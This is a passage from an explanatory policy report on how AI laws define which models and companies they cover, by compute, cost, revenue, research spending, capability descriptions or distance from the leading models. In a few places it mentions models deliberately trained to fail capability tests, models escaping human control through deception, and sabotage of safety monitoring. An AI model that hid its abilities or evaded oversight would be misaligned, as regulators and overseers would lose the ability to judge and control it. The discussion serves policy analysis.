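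They concede that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would allow for this when setting the threshold and have evaluators test the improved model.

Training after pre-training has become harder to dismiss as too small to matter. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that it took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, says that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on other methods that can also use a lot of compute, including training on text written by other models. The American state laws already count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.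 An explanatory recital in the EU Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a compute rule has to answer:

- A training run fails at 60% and restarts from a copy saved at 50%. Does the repeated work count twice?
- A developer tries a new technique on a model and it makes no difference. Does the computation still count?
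- A model keeps learning while customers use it. Does all the computation used to run it become training compute?
- A model above the threshold helps to discover a much more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold. Does the law cover the second model?

Legislators can answer all of these questions, but the answers will be technical and may soon be out of date. Two states could adopt the same number and still disagree about whether a model exceeds it. Companies would have reason to choose an accounting method that kept them just below the threshold, and regulators would have to investigate training practices to catch them.

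Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine techniques that save training compute while preserving or even increasing a model's ability. Most have ordinary commercial uses, so a developer may end up below a threshold without trying to avoid it. For each technique, they suggest how the law could adjust the count:

- Fine-tuning would count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant gain in performance, of about 2%, from roughly that point.
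- For a model that learns from an existing one, for example by distillation, regulators would assume that the developer saved up to a factor of ten. They could treat a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP as if it had taken as much as 2 × 10^26.
- For a large model that a developer builds by enlarging a smaller trained one, they would assume a saving of 20% to 76%. If the saving were 50%, a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^26.
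- Regulators would also consider the computation a model uses to answer questions, known as inference compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times more of it than usual can often make up for about 100 times less training compute.

These adjustments would bring the count closer to what a model can do, but they rest on rough figures. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind these figures were not designed to measure savings in compute. Inference compute is especially hard to account for because it depends on how the model is used. A customer who lets the model work on a problem for an hour uses far more than one who wants an answer in ten seconds, and the developer can't know in advance how long customers will let it run.

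California's SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning more simply. Its final version gave fine-tuned models their own threshold, so a developer that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. A company could have applied this rule without estimating any savings. But the rule would not have covered a capable model built from one below the original threshold.

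### Counting money instead

Training cost is closely related to compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic, and left out staff costs and all computation beyond pre-training. At $2.60 an hour, the larger run would cost just over $100 million and pass the cost threshold in SB 1047. A cost rule therefore has to specify whose prices to use and which expenses to include.

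Cost and compute thresholds also diverge over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years. A company that spends $100 million on computation could therefore get twice as much for the same money two years later, without getting any closer to a cost threshold. A compute threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies as prices fall.

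The state laws use revenue to assign their heavier duties. Revenue helps show whether a company can afford auditors and lawyers, but it is a poor measure of danger. A revenue threshold can also miss companies that have the money to comply, because an AI company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything.

Research spending avoids that problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using it to decide which companies to regulate, instead of any test for individual models. Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must be aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration.

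Three invented companies show how differently these measures work.

| Company | Above 10^26 FLOP? | Above $500 million in revenue? | Above $1 billion in research spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with no product, $3 billion a year in research spending and a best model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| A retailer with $60 billion in revenue, $400 million in AI research spending and one mediocre model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
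| A ten-person firm with $5 million in revenue and a strong hacking model distilled with 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies mainly because many of the risks do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a research secret that would let a foreign government build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold, and get results that one large model could not match.

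Company-level rules also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to say how much change makes a model new. A developer could instead report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, and disclose between reports any decision likely to produce a large gain. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their technology, so legislators would need to update the threshold less often.

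Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. The US government approves drugs one at a time, because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because widely used models face new attacks all the time and need constant monitoring.

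A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such subsidiaries as one company, for example by applying the tests of common control in banking law. Very few companies are at the frontier, so it would be easy to notice if one of them tried to split itself up.

Legislators can also combine spending with compute. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced in December 2026, that would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending figure includes computation and staff pay. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of the groups sponsoring it. Of the three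 companies in the table, the bill would cover only the laboratory. The compute threshold is low enough to include it, and the spending condition excludes the retailer.

The bill would limit the share of a covered company's computation that can go to frontier research. It would also make the company wait before using a new model to automate that research. These duties are much heavier than filing a report, and they depend on a reliable way to tell research from the company's other work.

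### Accounting for research compute

This distinction is hard to draw in a company with many other businesses. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which explains how it estimates who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI tries to separate computation for frontier AI at Google DeepMind and Meta from other uses, such as recommending advertisements. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is not clean and that it has no general definition of a frontier AI use.

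Methods for reporting money have had much longer to develop than methods for reporting compute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that companies can use standard accounting rules for revenue and spending, but there are no equivalent rules for compute. Even divisions of the same large company sometimes measure it differently. This favors a trigger based on dollars over one based on a company's total research compute, although the dollar figure still depends on which projects count as AI research.

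Two proposals published on November 17, 2026 try to fill the gap. They come from people who want to slow AI development by limiting the computation used to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job run on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.

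Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Such work includes training better models, producing or filtering training data, running experiments to improve methods, and using existing models to help with any of these. In their invented example, 64% of a company's computation goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

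The company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its error. It would also describe a random sample of around 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work. Projects that used more computation would be more likely to appear in the sample, so a company could not easily hide a large research program under a harmless label. An independent auditor would check the results.

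In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but they propose a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their computation for safety research and people outside them can use advanced models. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they largely ignore activities that use little computation.

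Dean and Larsen argue that determined cheating could defeat their basic system, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. That figure is an estimate of what an audit could achieve, not the result of one. Larsen and Dean (2026), a version for the AI Futures Project's blog also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggests limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computation, though they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. If the error means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%.

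An error of that size is a serious problem for a cap but a minor one for a test of which companies a law covers. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research is far above a $1 billion threshold even if its accountants are wrong by 20%.

Some of this information is becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

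### Effort as a proxy for a proxy

One objection to all these measures is that effort is only a loose proxy for capability, which is itself a loose proxy for risk. The AI company Cohere, in *The Limits of Thresholds*, points out that training data quality affects what a model can do, and that the setting in which people use it affects how much harm it can cause. A compute count includes neither factor, and research spending is even less closely tied to any particular model, since a company can spend billions on projects that fail.

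Regulators could measure capability somewhat more directly by using a model's loss, the error it makes when predicting text, instead of its compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could end up with very different abilities.

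Heim and Koessler reply that compute thresholds are acceptable as a crude filter, because capability tests can then show which precautions are necessary. This addresses the complaint that the thresholds cover some harmless models, but not that they miss dangerous ones.

Some capable models do fall below the thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to a forum discussion started by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training.

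A spending threshold deals with these cases well, because it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic whatever the count for any one model. It does not help with the ten-person firm in the table. Heim and Koessler suggest using other measures alongside compute, such as capability tests to catch the most able models and user numbers to catch the most widely used. They also expect other laws to deal with some risks from models trained with little compute.

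Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would continue to pose their own risks. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models could threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are most confident in recommending heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

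## The case for judging capability, by description or by comparison with the leaders

The ten-person firm with a strong hacking model falls outside every measure of effort, because it uses little computation and spends little money. A definition that describes hacking ability in words, without naming a score, could cover the firm's model. A relative definition could also cover it, if the model came close enough to the best ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order described abilities in words, and the EU AI Act mixes the two approaches.

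### Abilities a model has but does not show

Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for what others call a frontier model. As *Legal Considerations* sets out, a model had to meet several conditions at once. It had to have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw material such as text without human labels. It needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to be very good at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health, or be a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

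- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- escaping human control through deception or obfuscation.

The words "could be easily modified to exhibit" extend the definition to abilities that a model has but does not show. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse every question about nerve agents. The chatbot scores zero on a test of chemical weapons knowledge, but a few hours of fine-tuning would remove the refusals and leave the knowledge intact, so it could meet the definition. The order separately confirmed that a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

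The same wording in the order would cover a model that its developer deliberately trained to fail hacking tests, as long as someone could easily restore the ability. A fixed-score definition would exempt that model because of its low score. But officials applying the order would still have to discover the hidden ability, either by modifying the model themselves or by getting evidence from inside the company.

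The order did not define "easily" in terms of money, time or skill. Stripping the refusals from a downloaded model might take an afternoon and a few hundred dollars, while teaching a good general model to find software flaws might take specialists, months of work and several million dollars. Heim and Koessler estimate that changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, which suggests that a broad reading of "easily" would cover many models that look harmless today.

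The size condition caused the opposite problem. If the ten-person firm's hacking model had eight billion parameters, it would fall outside the definition however dangerous it was.

*Legal Considerations* notes that nobody can determine objectively and with high certainty whether a model performs at a high level on tasks that pose serious risks. The order's reporting duties depended instead on the placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording about modification was therefore never needed to settle a dispute over which companies had to report.

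### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU AI Act places its heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation approves of this definition because it compares models with the leaders instead of a fixed figure, so the standard rises as the leaders improve.

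Taken literally, the test would cover only the few models that match the leaders. In practice it is much broader, because the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation explains. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model in 2026 could present test results showing that the model was far behind the leaders.

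The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, it has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. One criterion is the number of registered users, so the Commission does not have to rely on capabilities alone. The reason *Legal Considerations* gives for counting users is that some models may cause harm in proportion to how many people use them.

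In their 2023 summary of workshops on regulating frontier AI, Toner and Fist described two ways to design such a rule. Legislators can start with a narrow definition and use further criteria to add models, or start with a broad one and let companies exempt themselves. The choice determines who has to produce the evidence. In the EU, which does both, the Commission must make the case for adding a model and a developer must make the case for removing one.

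Rebuttal also gives a developer a reason to make its model look weak. A company that wants an exemption benefits from low scores, even when they are low because it put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Officials therefore have to test the model themselves or find someone independent to do it, rather than simply accept the company's results.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. Its main enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of enforcement arose from incidents at AI laboratories, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews,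 2026).

The Commission may not have enough staff to use its judgment often. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Comparing a new model with the most advanced ones requires up-to-date tests of all of them, and the comparison may change with the next release. The compute presumption saves the unit much of this work.

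### The thresholds companies set for themselves

AI companies have more experience than governments in writing capability thresholds. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, in which a company says which abilities would require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

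Most of these policies describe abilities, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise between compute and risk thresholds, but warns that they can miss how people will use a model after release.

In their 2025 versions, four of the leading companies described the danger from weapons in different ways:

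| Company | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources in set scenarios, so that the expected harm increases on a severe scale |
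| Meta | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario that could lead to a catastrophe |

These thresholds resemble the first example in Executive Order 14110, but some are more precise about who receives the help and what the help is compared with. The comparison can change whether a model crosses the threshold. If a company builds a model that guides novices through making a toxin, and a rival has already released a free model that does this equally well, the company's model would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because no such help existed in 2021. It might not cross Meta's, because it would not be the only tool that enabled the attack.

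A threshold described in words also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, but it released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule this out. A company that waited for proof could have released the same model without those safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

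Each company also decides whether its own models meet its thresholds, and the result can delay a release or make it more expensive. This conflict of interest is a reason to have an outside body make that decision if the threshold determines which models a law covers.

### Flexible for officials, hard to predict for developers

An official who judges capability can weigh a mediocre test score against evidence that no benchmark includes. For example, experts may have watched a model break into a realistic company network, or a customer may have reported that the model took part in a real attack. A description such as "enables powerful cyberattacks" also stays meaningful when companies stop using a particular benchmark.

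The drawback is that two officials could examine the same model and reach different conclusions. Developers would have to guess how the regulator would decide, and a regulator that disliked a company could interpret the words strictly against it. In the United States, courts may also reject an agency's interpretation of a vague term.

The June 2026 order on cyber capabilities relies on a benchmark but still has this problem, because developers can't see the threshold. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.

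De Mooy suggests modelling this on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the technical limits above which its controls apply, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and a screening test, but keep the detailed hacking tests secret.

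De Mooy would also require officials to give a developer written reasons and a way to appeal. These steps would make arbitrary decisions harder to hide, but officials' judgments would be less predictable than a numerical threshold. A developer that knows officials are looking for "automated hacking" still doesn't know how much hacking ability is too much. De Mooy therefore wants a published compute or capability figure as a first screen, followed by fuller evaluations.

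Uncertainty also affects people who don't build models. De Mooy notes that Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days in the summer of 2026 under an export control order, which surprised the universities, banks and health systems that depended on them. A public definition would at least have let these customers know which of their suppliers faced this risk.

### Comparing a model with the leaders

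A relative definition removes some of this discretion because officials only have to decide how far a model is behind the best ones, not how much hacking ability is dangerous.

Toner and Fist distinguish this idea of the frontier from a fixed level of risk. Unlike a frontier that moves with the leaders, a fixed level would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, because ordinary models keep improving. A moving frontier can be "thin", including only models with unprecedented abilities, or "thicker", including some that are a little behind. Toner and Fist prefer a moving frontier, mainly because there is the most uncertainty about the newest models and the government most needs information about them.

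Two published definitions count models as frontier if they are less than about a year behind the leaders. The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks.

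The second definition includes systems, meaning models together with the software around them. This addresses one of De Mooy's concerns, that many dangerous abilities come from several models working together with tools and shared memory. For example, three ordinary models that share their findings might break into a network that none of them could enter alone. A definition based on testing each model separately would miss this.

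Brundage and colleagues also use a company's distance from the leaders to decide how much scrutiny it should get. They recommend a basic level of outside auditing for frontier AI in general and a more demanding level for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the more demanding level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. This approach is less abrupt than a single threshold that gives companies on one side full duties and those on the other side none.

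One justification for this approach is that people understand new models least. US chemicals law works in a similar way, as *Legal Considerations* explains. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States. It treats any substance not on the list as new and applies additional requirements to it. An AI law could treat a model as "frontier" until regulators know enough about its abilities and risks.

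A 12-month comparison also lets a developer know in advance which scores it would have to beat. A developer that plans in December 2026 to release a model the following June already knows which models will have been in wide use for a year by then. It can look up their scores, although it can't be sure how well its own model will do. A line set at a percentage of the current leader's score, or a compute threshold tied to the largest current model, would depend on what rivals did before the release.

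### Three months behind and six months behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate how far the best open-weight (downloadable) models were behind the best publicly available closed models. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

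A model is three months behind if it performs about as well as the best closed model did three months earlier. Kimi was therefore roughly level with the leader of early September 2026, and Ergo with the leader of early June. The table judges Kimi, Ergo and a hypothetical third model by two definitions, a 12-month one like that of Brundage and colleagues and an invented four-month one.

| Model | Distance behind the leader | Covered at 12 months? | Covered at four months? | When it would leave the 12-month definition if it never improved |
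|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | Yes | Yes | About September 2027 |
| Amazon's Ergo | About 6 months | Yes | No | About June 2027 |
| Hypothetical older model | 14 months | No | No | October 2026 |

The cutoff in months determines who has legal duties, just as the chosen score does in a fixed-score definition. A four-month cutoff would cover a Chinese model and exempt the best open-weight American one. Informal lists of the frontier differ just as much. In May, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven models from seven companies, including France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. The Center for American Progress says the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three US companies with a clear lead.

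Measuring the distance also requires an agreed test. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026), about twice Raschka's general figure. The two estimates have different dates, so new releases may explain part of the difference. But if both gaps held on the same day, a five-month definition would cover the best open-weight model if regulators used general benchmarks, but not if they used cybersecurity tests. A composite index would give regulators a single figure, but someone would have to choose how to weight the tests.

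Regulators must also agree on which model is the leader. Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones that the public could use. If a law had counted Anthropic's Mythos as the state of the art from its announcement in April 2026, when the public could not use it, the time limit on every weaker model's frontier status would have started immediately. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, the 12 months start only when a model is in wide use, so a company that keeps its best model private does not push its rivals out of the category.

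A relative definition can identify an open-weight model as frontier without giving regulators much power over it. Once people have downloaded the model, its developer can't withdraw it, so duties such as testing are most useful before release. Brundage and colleagues focus their auditing plan on closed models, partly because open ones don't pose the same access problems for auditors. The American framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves out open models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

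A Chinese company would have little reason to take part in a voluntary American framework anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the AI policy adviser Joseph Hoefer told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Daily Signal reported in August that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That would bring in American open-weight developers, but it would not by itself persuade Moonshot or Alibaba to submit anything.

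### When better models overtake a dangerous one

A threshold set relative to the leading models moves without a vote in the legislature or a new agency decision. It also stops covering a model when other companies release more capable ones, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases the first model that can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen. Within 18 months, the leading models are much better, and a dozen cheaper models can do what the first one did. Under a 12-month definition, the law would cover neither the first model nor the cheaper ones, although far more people would have access to the ability. A fixed description of the ability would cover all of them.

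Supporters of a relative line could reply that society would have had time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They could also argue that regulating the thirteenth model does little good when twelve others offer the same help. Both replies depend on facts that are not part of the definition. Screening may never improve, and if a dozen models have poor safeguards, that is not a reason to drop the duties on all of them.

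A legislature could instead use the comparison only to decide when a model comes under the law. The model would then stay covered until a regulator found it safe enough to exempt, much as the approach based on familiarity would require. The drawback is that someone would have to review a growing list of old models. Brundage and colleagues suggest another remedy, adding separate thresholds for particular dangers. These could also cover a specialized model that scores poorly on general tests but is very good at designing toxins.

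The number of models a time-based definition covers also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it would cover very few systems if progress slowed and many if progress were rapid. If the best model scored 40 a year ago and scores 60 today, the definition covers every model that scores at least 40. If the best model had instead scored 58 a year ago, a model that scores 57 today would be exempt, although it is almost as capable as the leader.

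## How algorithmic progress moves each kind of line

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same ability with less computation every year. As a result, ordinary models eventually reach a fixed benchmark score, while capable models start to fall below a compute threshold. Which problem is worse depends on how fast methods improve and on what legislators want the law to cover.

### Effective compute

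To compare models from different years, researchers adjust training compute for the quality of the methods. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a model trained today with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms, and should perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

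Suppose a certain ability takes C operations today, and the compute needed for it halves every d months. After t months, a developer needs:

compute needed = C × 2^(−t/d)

If the ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the compute it needs falls to 10^25 after about 3.3 halvings. That takes about 27 months if d is 8, and about 53 months if d is 16. If a model only just crosses the American threshold in December 2026, a model below the EU's threshold could match it by about March 2029 in the first case and May 2031 in the second.

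Both halving times come from published estimates. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and others. Most researchers now quote yearly rates. Halving every eight months is about a 2.8-fold reduction per year, and halving every 16 months is about a 1.7-fold reduction.

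### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from the 2024 study and is usually rounded to threefold a year. The study fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training. It also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong, and Ho concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the argument is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

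Newer work uses better measures of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since Meta trained the models in each generation with the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

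The estimate of k rests on only 12 models and varies a lot with the generation used. Llama 2 gives a reduction of about 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 about 20 times. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT ran experiments instead of comparing existing models. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much more compute the models needed without them. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. But they had to extrapolate from tiny training runs to ones many thousands of times larger, and they left out everything invented since 2023.

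The highest figures come from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. On that line, the compute needed to reach a level that earlier models had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

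After reviewing this literature, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is about 10× a year with all training included. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, but suggests that these numbers are themselves rough.

| Estimate | Reduction in compute per year | Range given | Time for an ability to go from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of language models | 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 | 27 months |
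| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | None for the yearly rate | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 times | 3 to 40 | 13 months |
| Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |

Ho's range of 2 to 50 per year means the tenfold drop could take anywhere from seven months to more than three years, and even three years is short compared with how long a statute usually stays in force.

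### Why the estimates disagree

Matching last year's best model is easier than beating it. Suppose one laboratory trains the world's best model with 10^26 FLOP. A year later, a rival matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute, by copying published methods and training on the first model's answers. In that year, the first laboratory's own discoveries may have made its next model only three times as efficient. MIRI measured the compute needed to catch up, while the other estimates are mostly meant to measure how much the leaders' methods improve.

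Legislators who worry about dangerous models below a compute threshold should look at how much compute it takes to match an existing model, because a model that matches a dangerous one with less compute can do the same harm. The higher estimates of algorithmic progress are therefore more relevant to them, but they are also the least reliable. A trend based on a few models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would amount to a 240-million-fold gain in a year.

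The gain from an algorithmic improvement can also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements they tested helped small and large models about equally, and that together these gave less than a tenfold gain. The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, which nearly all of today's models use. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. This switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for most of the progress they estimate.

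This strengthens the case for compute thresholds. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, small developers benefit less from new methods, and fewer dangerous models will fall far below the threshold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a related finding, that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop the most important advances and show that they worked. Even if both findings hold, a small company can still use an advance that a large one has already developed.

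Better training data explains much of the remaining disagreement. Ho notes that progress of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. He thinks data probably accounts for most of the gain. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are held fixed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small experiment comparing improvements in models and in data since 2019. In that experiment, better data contributed more than better models, but Patel and Han, who ran it, caution against simply crediting data with most of the progress in that period.

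Developers can choose training data to improve whatever abilities researchers measure. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Qwen3, whose training included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. Some measured progress is therefore specific to what the benchmarks test. That progress still matters for a law if the benchmarks measure the abilities that legislators fear.

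Some similar figures measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times between six and eight months. One is the 2024 estimate for training, but another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the price of running models. It found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. Those rates measure how quickly an ability becomes affordable to users, not how quickly new developers can build it.

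### What happens to a fixed line

The table below follows one ability over four years. It first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, costing $140 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Methods then improve threefold a year, and each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. Both rates are those used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The fixed score is the first model's score.

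| December | Compute needed | Cost | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? | Meets the fixed score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
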